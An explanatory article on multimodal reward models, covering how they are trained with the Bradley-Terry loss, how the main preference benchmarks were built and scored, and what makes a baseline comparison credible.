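# What makes a baseline credible for multimodal reward models, and how reward models are evaluated on preference benchmarks

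## What is a multimodal reward model, and what does a preference benchmark measure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and one or more answers and returns a score or ranking as a stand-in for human judgment. A multimodal reward model does this where the prompt or answers include images, video or audio as well as text. Developers need these stand-ins because a chatbot in training produces far more answers than people could read. They compare reward models mainly on preference benchmarks, which are fixed test sets of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The main result is usually the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks the chosen answer higher.

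The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and then adjust the policy (the model that writes the answers) so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only on the kind of answers it was trained on.

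Multimodal reward models have uses beyond training a policy. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, trained a policy with their reward model and then also used the reward model for Best-of-N selection, which generates N answers to the same prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. They also used it to filter training data. Low scores in existing image and video datasets pointed to empty answers, descriptions of things not in the picture, and questions paired with the wrong picture. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, include evaluation as another use, since a reward model can grade open-ended answers that have no answer key.

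### What an image changes

A multimodal reward model scores an answer y to a prompt x, as a text-only reward model does, but the prompt also contains a picture. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) includes four kinds of task in multimodal reward modeling. In image and video understanding, the model compares written answers about an image or a video. In image and video generation, it compares images or videos made from a written description.

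Often the picture is the only evidence for choosing between the two answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caption that reads "two brown horses beside a red fence" and a copy in which the fence is blue. The captions match in length and style, so someone who cannot see the photograph has no grounds for preferring either. The 16 vision-language models (which take in images and text) tested in *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) were weak at this kind of judgment. They erred on more than 67% of the pairs that depended on recognising an object or noticing whether it was there, compared with 41.8% of the reasoning pairs.

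Multimodal preference data also takes a lot of labor to collect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) employed more than 50 annotators for two months to get about 120,000 ranked pairs for the dataset in *MM-RLHF*, and a question with long answers took over eight minutes on average. Text-only preference data is far more plentiful, and Wang and colleagues could draw on a public set of about a million examples.

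### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models that output a number learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden quality r, and that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is the sigmoid function σ applied to the difference r₁ − r₂. The difference in reward is therefore the log odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other, which is how *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, explains it. Training then looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative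 logarithms, so each pair contributes

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

If the photograph in the horse example shows a red fence, a reward model might score the correct caption 1.5 and the altered one 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. With the two scores swapped, σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. If both captions get the same score, the loss is 0.69. The gradient on each score has magnitude 1 − σ, so training adjusts the scores more strongly when the model has the order wrong (0.73) than when it has the order right (0.27).

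Now add 100 to both scores. The difference is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. The same goes for any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, because

(r(chosen) + c(x)) − (r(rejected) + c(x)) = r(chosen) − r(rejected).

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. They show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy in reinforcement learning with the penalty described above. Best-of-N also selects the same answer with either function.

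Filtering, by contrast, compares answers to different prompts. If the horse caption scores 1.5 and an answer about a bar chart scores 0.9, a cutoff of 1.0 removes the chart answer. Adding 1 to every score on the chart prompt would keep that answer without changing the training loss, so the loss gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts. The InstructGPT team shifted their scores before reinforcement learning so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero, but adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between prompts.

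The prompt-level offset in a score can still be useful. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored a pool of text answers with six open reward models, kept the top 30%, and checked how human raters had marked the kept answers. The kept sets averaged between 3.20 and 3.33 on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt. This preserves every ranking within a prompt, but the kept sets got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So training seems to leave some useful information in the offset, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain it.

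### Three kinds of reward model

Multimodal reward models come in three kinds, which differ in what they take in, what they put out and how much a judgment costs.

| Kind | Input | Output | Cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Prompt and one answer | One number | One pass through the model per answer |
| Critic-based | Prompt and one answer | A written critique, then one number | One written critique per answer, plus the scoring |
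| Generative | Prompt and, usually, two answers | A verdict in words, often after written reasoning | One written text per pair, often several |

Papers use different names for the three kinds of reward model. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) calls them discriminative, semi-scalar and generative, while *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the scalar kind "naive".

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a pretrained vision-language model (the backbone) and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head, a small layer that outputs a single number. Zang and colleagues froze the parts of their backbone that process images and trained only the language part and the head. Li and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, froze the whole backbone, which left 2,048 parameters to train in their smallest model. Scalar models are fast, but they don't explain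 their scores.

The critic-based reward model that Zhang and colleagues describe in *MM-RLHF* keeps the layer that writes text and adds a scoring head. The model first writes a critique of the answer, and the head then turns the prompt, answer and critique into a number. For training, people explained their rankings, and GPT-4o expanded the terse explanations. The model's critiques limit its accuracy, which reached about 90% when human critiques replaced them at test time.

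A generative reward model writes out which answer is better. R1-Reward, for instance, takes a question and two answers, reasons in text, and ends with "1" or "2". Training can be as simple as raising the probability of the correct label, or it can use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Any capable vision-language model can also compare two answers when prompted, without reward training. A backbone used this way is an untrained judge.

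Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, distinguishes pointwise scoring, where the model scores each answer separately, from pairwise scoring, where it compares two answers. Pointwise scores cannot depend on the order of the answers, and they always produce a consistent ranking. Pairwise verdicts can be inconsistent, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, and they can change when the two answers swap places. For this reason, Li and colleagues, in *VL-RewardBench*, query each judge five times per pair, with the answers in random order, and take the majority verdict.

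Written pairwise judgments can slow down reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every answer. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues had a policy write eight answers per prompt. Their scalar model needed to produce only eight scores. To get comparable rewards from R1-Reward, they obtained a written judgment for each of the 56 ordered pairs (8 × 7) and added up the results, and waiting for rewards took a substantial part of the training time. Best-of-N needs only one winner, so a knockout of seven comparisons would be enough.

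Researchers have not settled on which kind is best. Wang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the standard approach had shifted from scalar to generative models. A month later, *DT2IT-MRM* presented a new scalar model and said the advantages of scalar models are that they are simple and need little computing power.

### What the benchmarks count

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) gives a typical benchmark item, consisting of a photograph of some food, the question "What can you cook with these items", a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The meaning of the labels depends on the category. In most of its categories, the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong. In one category, both answers are correct or both are wrong, and the label records which one people preferred.

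Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks the chosen answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Macro accuracy is the average of the accuracies in each task category, so every category counts equally regardless of size. Acc+, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with the MM-RLHF benchmark, is the share of prompts for which the model ranks every pair correctly. It can differ from pairwise accuracy when a prompt has more than two answers, since three ranked answers make three pairs.

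An invented test of four prompts shows how far these can drift apart.

| Prompt | Category | Pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Description | 3 | 3 |
| B | Description | 3 | 2 |
| C | Charts | 1 | 1 |
| D | Charts | 1 | 0 |

The model ranks 6 of 8 pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 75%. It gets 5 of 6 right in the description category (83.3%) and 1 of 2 in charts (50%), so its macro accuracy, the average of the two categories, is 66.7%. It ranks every pair correctly for only two of the four prompts, A and C, so its Acc+ is 50%.

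That 50% is above chance, which for Acc+ varies with the number of answers per prompt. Tossing a coin for each pair would get all three pairs of a three-answer prompt right one time in eight, and would average 31% on this test. A scalar model with random scores would average 33%, because for three answers it picks one of only six possible orderings.

The choice of metric can change which model scores higher. Because 749 of the 1,250 pairs in VL-RewardBench concern hallucination, Li and colleagues recommend macro accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category. *BaseReward*, by Zhang and colleagues, lists results for this benchmark in which GPT-4o and IXC-2.5-Reward, the scalar model of Zang and colleagues, each judge 65.8% of all pairs correctly. On macro accuracy, IXC-2.5-Reward leads by 70.0% to 62.4%, almost entirely because of its results on general instructions, the smallest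 category, with 183 pairs.

Pairwise accuracy counts a small difference between two scores the same as a large one, and it never compares scores on different prompts. In one experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the reward model with the higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) was the worse data filter, and the answers it kept were rated 0.12 points lower than those the other model kept. The answers in a benchmark are also fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones, so a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy.

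### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers on reward models use the word "baseline" in two senses, and *BaseReward* uses both. In its subtitle, "A Strong Baseline for Multimodal Reward Model", the word means a recipe for others to build on. The recipe combines a Qwen2.5-VL-7B backbone, a two-layer reward head, 2.8 million preference pairs and the plain Bradley-Terry loss. In a later section called "Baseline Algorithms", the word means the models that BaseReward is compared with in the results tables, including GPT-4o and IXC-2.5-Reward. The same model can be a baseline in both senses, because other papers soon include a
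 widely used recipe in their own comparisons.

A credible baseline should be as strong as its components allow. If its developers neglected the data or the learning rate, a later improvement may only correct that neglect. A fair comparison also requires every model to be tested on the same pairs, with the same metric and the same number of attempts. The number of attempts alone can change a result substantially. *R1-Reward* (Zhang et al.) reports a gain of 8.4% over the previous best on VL-RewardBench, which rises to 13.5% when the model's answer is the most frequent of its five verdicts.

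The choice of comparator matters just as much. The largest model in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li et al.), a small head on a frozen 32-billion-parameter backbone, matches or beats GPT-4o on three benchmarks. On one of them, MMRB2, the paper also tests the backbone itself as a judge, with no reward training, and it scores 64.6% against 59.9% for the head. The head needs much less compute, because it takes one pass per answer while the judge has to write a verdict for each order of the two answers. But a comparison with GPT-4o alone would not have shown that the backbone was already 4.7 points more accurate than the head.

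## How were the main multimodal preference benchmarks made?

Papers on multimodal reward models usually report three benchmarks: VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench. *BaseReward* (Zhang and colleagues) and *DT2IT-MRM* both use this set. The three teams that built the benchmarks used different methods to obtain answers and labels and to find difficult pairs. A score of 60% can be good on one benchmark and poor on another.

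### VL-RewardBench

Li and colleagues started from seven existing datasets.

| Dataset | Category | Labels in the original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | General instructions | GPT-4V's preferences (only the 681 human-verified samples) |
| WildVision | General instructions | Preferences of people using an online demo |
| POVID | Hallucination | Rejected answers made by adding errors to good image descriptions |
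| RLAIF-V | Hallucination | AI judgments of how faithful an answer is to the image |
| RLHF-V | Hallucination | Human preferences |
| MMMU-Pro | Reasoning | Correct answers only, no preference pairs |
| MathVerse | Reasoning | Correct answers only, no preference pairs |

The general and hallucination datasets already had preference pairs, but many were too easy. To find hard ones, the team used four small vision-language models as judges: Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B-si. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and the majority counted as its verdict. The team kept only the pairs that all four models got wrong, which left 3,785.

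Li and colleagues built the test from the failures of small models because they reasoned that a mistake shared by several of them is more likely to reflect something that vision-language models in general find hard. Some failures of the best current model might be peculiar to that model, and a test made from them could go out of date with the next release.

This kind of filter also collects wrong labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label, and that each of four models identifies the better answer 80% of the time, independently of the others. All four will disagree with the label on about 20 of the mislabelled pairs (0.8⁴ × 50) and on only 1 or 2 of the 950 correctly labelled ones (0.2⁴ × 950). Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real proportion of wrong labels is less extreme. A benchmark made this way still needs a thorough human check.

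Three members of the team did that check, and two others reviewed the result. They removed pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both answers were wrong, and pairs whose answers differed only in style. They also removed pairs with poor images or with questions that needed more than graduate-level expertise. This left 932 of the 3,785 pairs, about a quarter.

The reasoning pairs had to be made from scratch, so GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote answers to MMMU-Pro and MathVerse questions. The team paired two answers only if their word counts differed by less than 10% of the shorter answer's count. GPT-4o drafted a label for each of the 1,204 pairs. People checked these labels against the known correct answers, dropped pairs with two wrong answers, and, where both answers were correct, preferred the one with more complete and logical reasoning. This left 318 pairs.

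GPT-4o later scored highest of any judge on these reasoning pairs, with 70.5% against 64.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written some of the answers and drafted all the labels. The answer key limits that advantage, but less so when both answers are correct.

The total is 1,250 pairs. Later papers, including *DT2IT-MRM*, use 1,247, a difference too small to matter.

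### What the filter does to scores

Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, scores 28.3% on the finished benchmark, far below chance.

This is because the model's majority verdict had been wrong on all 932 filtered pairs. When Li and colleagues tested it again, with five verdicts per pair, it got 19.1% of the hallucination pairs and 31.6% of the general pairs right. It probably scored above zero only because its verdicts vary from run to run. On the reasoning pairs, which were selected without using its verdicts, it scored 51.1%.

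Most of the benchmark's difficulty comes from how its pairs were selected. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 57.6% and 67.2% on it, but both scored above 95% when Li and colleagues tested them on randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks. So Qwen2-VL-7B's score of 28.3% doesn't mean that it is worse than a coin toss at judging answers in general.

The filter also lowers the scores of models that were not used for filtering, apparently because they share the usual weaknesses of small models from 2024. LLaVA-OneVision-7B-ov, a close relative of one filtering model, scores 29.6%, and Qwen2-VL-72B, a larger version of another, scores 39.5%. Phi-3.5-Vision, which comes from a different family, scores only 28.2%.

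This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a filtering model as a baseline. Suppose a team trains a reward model from Qwen2-VL-7B and reports its gain over the original model. If training only made the verdicts random, accuracy would still rise by almost 22 points, from 28.3% to 50%.

Li and colleagues' own paper has a milder case. They report that training LLaVA-OneVision-7B-ov as a critic raised its accuracy by 14.7 points, to 52.9%. The untrained model therefore scored 38.2%, which is 11.8 points below random guessing. A second critic, trained to compare two answers directly, gained 9.2 points overall. On the unfiltered reasoning pairs it reached 60.0%, about 3 points above the untrained model's 57.1% in the main results, though this comparison is rough because the critic results come from a slightly smaller set of pairs. Critic training may well have helped, but the headline gain is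 a poor measure of how much.

A newer backbone avoids some of this. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma et al., 2026) reports a macro accuracy of 66.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, had scored 33.9%. The newer model is surely better, but it also wasn't used to choose the pairs, and the two scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed to the difference. A team that has to use one of the filtering models as its baseline should at least report results on the reasoning pairs separately and add a second benchmark.

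### Multimodal RewardBench

Yasunaga and colleagues did not use judges to select difficult pairs. They covered six areas, two of which have separate parts:

| Area | Pairs | Source of prompts | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | VisitBench, Nocaps | A model's answer with a major error |
| General preference | 654 | VisitBench, Nocaps | The answer that people liked less |
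| Knowledge | 630 | MMMU-Pro | A wrong answer from the model that wrote the chosen one |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 514 | MathVista | A wrong answer from the model that wrote the chosen one |
| Reasoning: coding | 582 | EMMA-Coding, Image2Struct | Incorrect code |
| Safety: bias | 508 | PAIRS | An unfounded judgment about a person |
| Safety: toxicity | 500 | Hateful Memes | The wrong choice of "yes" or "no" |
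| Visual question answering | 1,200 | RealWorldQA, SEED-Bench, MMBench | A wrong option or number |

For general correctness and general preference, the team picked two of six models at random to answer each prompt. Three annotators then marked each answer as correct or incorrect and said which was better. If the majority found one answer correct and the other incorrect, the pair went into general correctness. The rest went into general preference, with the annotators' choice as the label. The team dropped pairs that the majority considered equal or on which all three annotators disagreed.

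In knowledge and mathematics, both answers in a pair come from the same model, so that the label can't be guessed from differences in style between models. The team picked a model at random for each prompt, sampled ten answers with written reasoning, and took one that reached the correct result and one that didn't. They discarded the 20% of prompts whose ten answers were all correct or all wrong. Experts, paid $250 an hour, then checked the reasoning in the correct answers. They found flaws in 40% of the remaining cases, and the team removed those too.

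This procedure also filters by difficulty, but it measures difficulty by whether a model can answer the question. A pair could be kept even if every judge got it right, so an untrained judge doesn't have the disadvantage that Qwen2-VL-7B has on VL-RewardBench.

The labels for the other 2,790 pairs, more than half of the total, come from existing answer keys. For a multiple-choice question, the chosen answer is the correct option and the rejected answer is another option. The bias pairs come from questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the chosen answer is always "unclear". A reward model could get all the bias pairs right by always preferring "unclear", without using the photograph.

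For the LaTeX coding pairs, the chosen answer is the dataset's own source code for an equation, table or algorithm. The rejected answer is a model's attempt to reproduce it, which the team counted as wrong if the compiled image's similarity to the original was below 0.7.

The team could not release the 500 toxicity pairs because of the Hateful Memes licence, so everyone else works with 4,711 of the 5,211 pairs. The missing pairs are among the hardest in the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60.6% on them and 72.0% on the full set. Without them, its score works out at 73.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rises from 72.0% to 73.4%.

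Some papers mix scores from the two versions. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compare their model's 70.5%, which excludes toxicity, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 72.0%, which includes it, and conclude that their model matches Claude. On the released pairs, the gap is 2.7 points, not 1.5.

### MM-RLHF-RewardBench

The smallest of the three benchmarks is a sample from MM-RLHF, a training dataset. Zhang and colleagues built the dataset by grouping 10 million examples by image similarity and sampling about 30,000 prompts across the groups. The answers came from large models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B. Annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked the answers to each prompt.

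When all the answers were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they made a worse one by adding errors. This avoided ties in the training data, but it means that people wrote all or part of some answers in the dataset.

The team built the benchmark from 10 prompts drawn at random from each category of the dataset. Each prompt has several ranked answers, which gave 170 pairs in total. The team did not filter for difficulty.

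Random sampling is simple and treats all judges alike, but it means that a reward model trained on MM-RLHF is tested on the same kinds of prompts, with answers from the same models and labels from the same annotators. MM-RLHF-Reward-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on this dataset, scores 85.0% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, against 80.6% for R1-Reward. The benchmark has only 170 pairs, so this lead amounts to seven or eight pairs. In the results that Yang and colleagues collected, MM-RLHF-Reward-7B scores far below R1-Reward on Multimodal RewardBench (67.1% against 82.2%) and VL-RewardBench (51.0% against 71.4%).

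### Multimodal RewardBench 2

The benchmarks above compare written answers. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, also included answers that are images. Their benchmark, MMRB2 for short, has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks:

- making an image from a description
- editing one to three images as instructed
- writing an answer that mixes text and images, such as an illustrated story
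- solving visual puzzles, where the answer may include sketches as well as text

The answers come from 23 models and agents.

For the first three tasks, the team used nine judges, ranging from Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5, to remove easy pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. The team discarded a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts (at least 17 of the 18) favoured the same answer.

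Unlike the VL-RewardBench filter, this one didn't use labels, because people had not yet labelled the pairs. It removed pairs that nearly all judges got wrong as well as those that nearly all got right. If one judge disagrees with the other eight in both orders, agreement is 16 of 18, or 89%, and the pair stays in. The filter therefore isn't quite neutral, since it keeps the pairs that only a weak judge gets wrong and removes many of the easy pairs that the same judge gets right.

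Three annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had produced which answer. The team dropped pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart or averaged close to the middle. The team collected ratings for about 5,900 pairs and kept 3,000.

The team built the puzzle pairs differently, without filtering by judges. It first set aside answers with a wrong result, and annotators checked the reasoning in the others. Each pair combines a correct, well-reasoned answer with one that has a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

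Hu and colleagues tested every judge on both orders of each pair. The results for the leading judges were:

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best open-weight judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 74.4% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 64.1% (Qwen3-VL-32B) |
| Image editing | 74.9% | 73.8% | 71.3% | 67.3% (Qwen3-VL-32B) |
| Mixed text and images | 76.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% | 70.5% (Qwen3-VL-32B) |
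| Visual reasoning | 79.5% | 70.2% | 66.6% | 57.3% (Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B) |

All of these are untrained judges. Models trained on human preferences mostly did worse than Qwen3-VL-32B. The best of them on image generation, HPSv3, reached 60.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of these reward models were trained on images from older generators and judge newer images poorly.

They also conclude that preference training substantially improves accuracy, because UnifiedReward scores 59.8% on image generation and its backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 50.4%. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B was one of the nine filtering judges, so the filtering may have lowered its score and produced some of the 9.4-point gain. On the reasoning task, where judges did no filtering, UnifiedReward was 1.4 points ahead of its backbone. This smaller gain doesn't prove that filtering lowered the backbone's image-generation score, since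 preference training could help less with puzzles.

Just over half of the pairs (57.4%) compare two answers from the same model, and these were harder to judge on the three generation tasks. On image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 70.4% of same-model pairs and 79.7% of different-model pairs. For the top five judges on each generation task, the gap ranged from 4.5 to 12.7 points. When the answers come from different models, a judge can often do well just by recognising the stronger model's output. The reasoning task showed no consistent gap, so it's unclear how far this applies to benchmarks of written answers.

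Another problem with the reasoning pairs was that judges tended to favor answers with an image over text-only answers. When a pair had one of each, GPT-5 chose the answer people preferred 88.2% of the time if that answer had the image, and 38.9% of the time if it was only text.

### Ties, stated criteria and rankings

All of these benchmarks require a choice between two answers, and their makers threw out pairs that people considered equal. Jin and colleagues kept the ties in Omni-RewardBench, which has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks, including video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair has a written criterion, and the label records which answer meets it better, or that neither does. The same two answers can therefore have different labels under different criteria. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. The team discarded 23% of the examples because their criteria were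 invalid, and then another 15% because the labels conflicted.

The team scores each model twice, first on the usual choice between two answers and then with a tie as a third option, where random guessing gets 33%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76.7% without ties and 66.5% with them.

A scalar reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so it needs a rule for declaring a tie. Jin and colleagues call a pair tied if the scores differ by less than a threshold, which they choose to maximize the model's accuracy on the benchmark. This fits the threshold to the test data, whereas a generative judge declares ties itself. The difference could matter when results are close. With ties included, the scalar model that Jin and colleagues trained scores 65.4%, and the untrained judge Gemma-3-27B scores 65.1%.

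Another problem with that lead is that the overall score averages only the tasks a model can handle. Gemma-3-27B doesn't take audio, so it was tested on seven of the nine. On those seven tasks, Jin and colleagues' model averages 64.8%, slightly below Gemma. The effect is larger for GPT-4o, whose overall score with ties is 64.6%, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 66.5%. On the seven tasks that both attempted, GPT-4o leads by 67.8% to 66.5%.

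Two benchmarks are called Omni-RewardBench. The one by Chan, Zhou and colleagues is for generative reward models that handle text, audio and images. Scores on one benchmark can't be used to infer scores on the other.

Other benchmarks assess the individual steps in an answer. Wu describes SVIP, which turns reasoning about an image into a program and uses the program to label each step automatically. VLRMBench covers reasoning steps, whole answers and critiques of errors, and people checked its labels.

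Yang and colleagues made two benchmarks for ranking answers, because Best-of-N selection and many kinds of reinforcement learning compare more than two answers at a time. For MR²Bench-Image, people ranked eight models' answers to each of 240 prompts. The prompts came from real conversations on a chatbot website and are split equally among visual questions, safety and visual reasoning.

MR²Bench-Video has 495 questions about videos and answers from 19 models. Ranking 19 answers at once would be very hard, so annotators compared them two at a time, making about 94,000 comparisons. Such preferences can form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The team therefore combined the comparisons into a graph, with an arrow from each preferred answer to the one it beat, and removed 22% of the arrows to eliminate the cycles. This left a consistent ranking for each question.

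The main test on both benchmarks uses four answers per prompt, and a model is right if it gives its highest score to the answer that people ranked first. Random guessing gets 25%. On images, GPT-5 got 87.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 72.9%, though GPT-5 had written some of the answers and may favour its own. On videos, GPT-5 got 50.1%, and the highest score was 50.7%, from the 4-billion-parameter reward model that Yang and colleagues trained.

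## What does a strong baseline consist of?

The most thorough attempt at a baseline recipe so far is *BaseReward* (Zhang et al., September 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation study, starting from a default setup and changing one part at a time. The default backbone is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The default data is about 200,000 preference pairs, first compiled for R1-Reward from datasets including MM-RLHF, VLFeedback and RLHF-V.

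### Scalar, critic-based or generative

Zhang and colleagues first compared the three kinds of reward model on the default data. The scores below are macro accuracies.

| Reward model | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 64.4% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| Critic-based | 63.9% | 62.8% | 63.3% |
| Scalar | 64.5% | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| Generative, verdict only | 69.3% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
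| Generative, with written reasoning | 72.5% | 64.1% | 68.3% |
| R1-Reward (written reasoning and reinforcement learning) | 82.2% | 71.4% | 76.8% |

(The paper prints 60.4% as the critic-based average, but its two scores average 63.3%.)

R1-Reward has the best average, though the scalar model beats it on VL-RewardBench. R1-Reward also learned from more than the labels. Zhang and colleagues first trained it to imitate reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for the 200,000 pairs, then used reinforcement learning on the pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged at its first attempt. R1-Reward's lead could therefore come from being generative, from GPT-4o's help or from the reinforcement learning.

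The generative model that writes only "1" or "2" is a closer match for the scalar model, since both learn from the labels alone. Their averages are 1.2 points apart. On Multimodal RewardBench the generative model leads by 4.8 points, but almost all of that lead comes from the bias pairs, where it scores 75.3% and the scalar model scores 42.9%. Over the other six categories, the generative model averages 68.3% and the scalar model 68.1%. The chosen answer in every bias pair is "unclear", so the gap may only reflect how often each model prefers that answer.

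R1-Reward's own scores are in dispute. *DT2IT-MRM* reports that, in a rerun, the released model judged only 50.8% of all pairs correctly on VL-RewardBench and 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. According to that paper, the original evaluation always showed the chosen answer first, which helps any model that leans towards the first answer. The model also often got stuck in repetitive loops and gave no readable verdict. If the rerun counted those cases as errors, its scores understate how well the model judges when it does reach a verdict. R1-Reward did reasonably well when Yang and colleagues tested it on their four-answer image benchmark, scoring 58.8% where guessing gets 25%. The two scalar models they took from other teams scored 52.9% and 55.0%.

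Zhang and colleagues chose the scalar model for *BaseReward* mainly because it is simple and takes little compute to run during reinforcement learning. They also argued that the generative models' advantage in coding and safety came from knowledge already in the backbone, and that a scalar model could catch up with the right data. The results only partly supported this. Their final scalar model, trained on far more data, rose from 42.9% to 81.5% on the bias pairs but only from 49.3% to 50.3% on coding, which is still no better than guessing.

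Wang and colleagues made a second matched comparison in *MSRL*, with InternVL3.5 as the backbone and the same multimodal data for both kinds.

| Backbone size | Kind | VL-RewardBench (macro) | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Scalar | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| 4B | Generative | 60.5% | 69.3% |
| 8B | Scalar | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| 8B | Generative | 66.6% | 76.2% |

The scalar model is slightly ahead at the smaller size and the generative model at the larger. Wang and colleagues then raised the 8B generative model's scores to 75.9% and 80.5% with a longer training programme that began with 400,000 text-only pairs. They did not train the scalar model on those pairs, so their results don't show which kind gains more from them. In the matched comparisons, whether a model is scalar or generative matters less than its training data.

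### The reward head

The simplest reward head is one linear layer. It turns the backbone's internal representation of the prompt and answer, a long list of numbers h, into a score:

r = w · h + b

A two-layer head puts a nonlinear function between two such steps:

r = w₂ · f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Zhang and colleagues tried several versions. The function they settled on is SiLU, which multiplies a number z by the sigmoid σ(z).

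| Layers | Function f | VL-RewardBench (all pairs) | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| 2 | None | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1% | 88.2% |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5% | 88.8% |

The two-layer SiLU head scores 5.3 points higher than the linear one on VL-RewardBench, but the first two heads in the table give reason for caution about such gains. Two linear layers without a nonlinear function between them are equivalent to one, because w₂ · (W₁h + b₁) + b₂ is just another weighted sum of h plus a constant. The first two heads can therefore represent the same scores, and any difference between them comes from how training happened to go. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench that difference is 2.9 points, or five pairs out of 170. The deeper heads show no steady trend either, as scores fall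 2.3 points from three layers to four and rise 4.4 from four to five.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with another backbone, Molmo2-4B, and 73,000 training examples. SiLU again came first, averaging 64.8% over six benchmarks, but the linear head was close behind at 64.0%. On VL-RewardBench, the two were practically equal (62.1% and 62.0%), while Tanh, which had the worst overall average, scored 69.1%. The results match *BaseReward* on which head is best but not on the size of the gain, though Yang and colleagues present them as agreement. A two-layer SiLU head is a sensible default, but a linear head probably performs almost as well.

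In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues tested which of the backbone's layers the head should take its input from, which *BaseReward* does not test. They trained a linear head on a frozen backbone and found that the best layer was 4 to 12 layers below the top, depending on the model. For the 4-billion-parameter backbone, moving from the last layer to the best one gained 5.8 points. Changing the loss, doubling the number of steps or using four times as many pairs changed their smallest model's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. When developers train the backbone as well, its upper layers can adapt to the task, so the choice of layer may matter less.

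### Extra terms in the loss

Zhang and colleagues also tried two common additions to the Bradley-Terry loss. One is a penalty that pulls the scores towards zero:

penalty = λ × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

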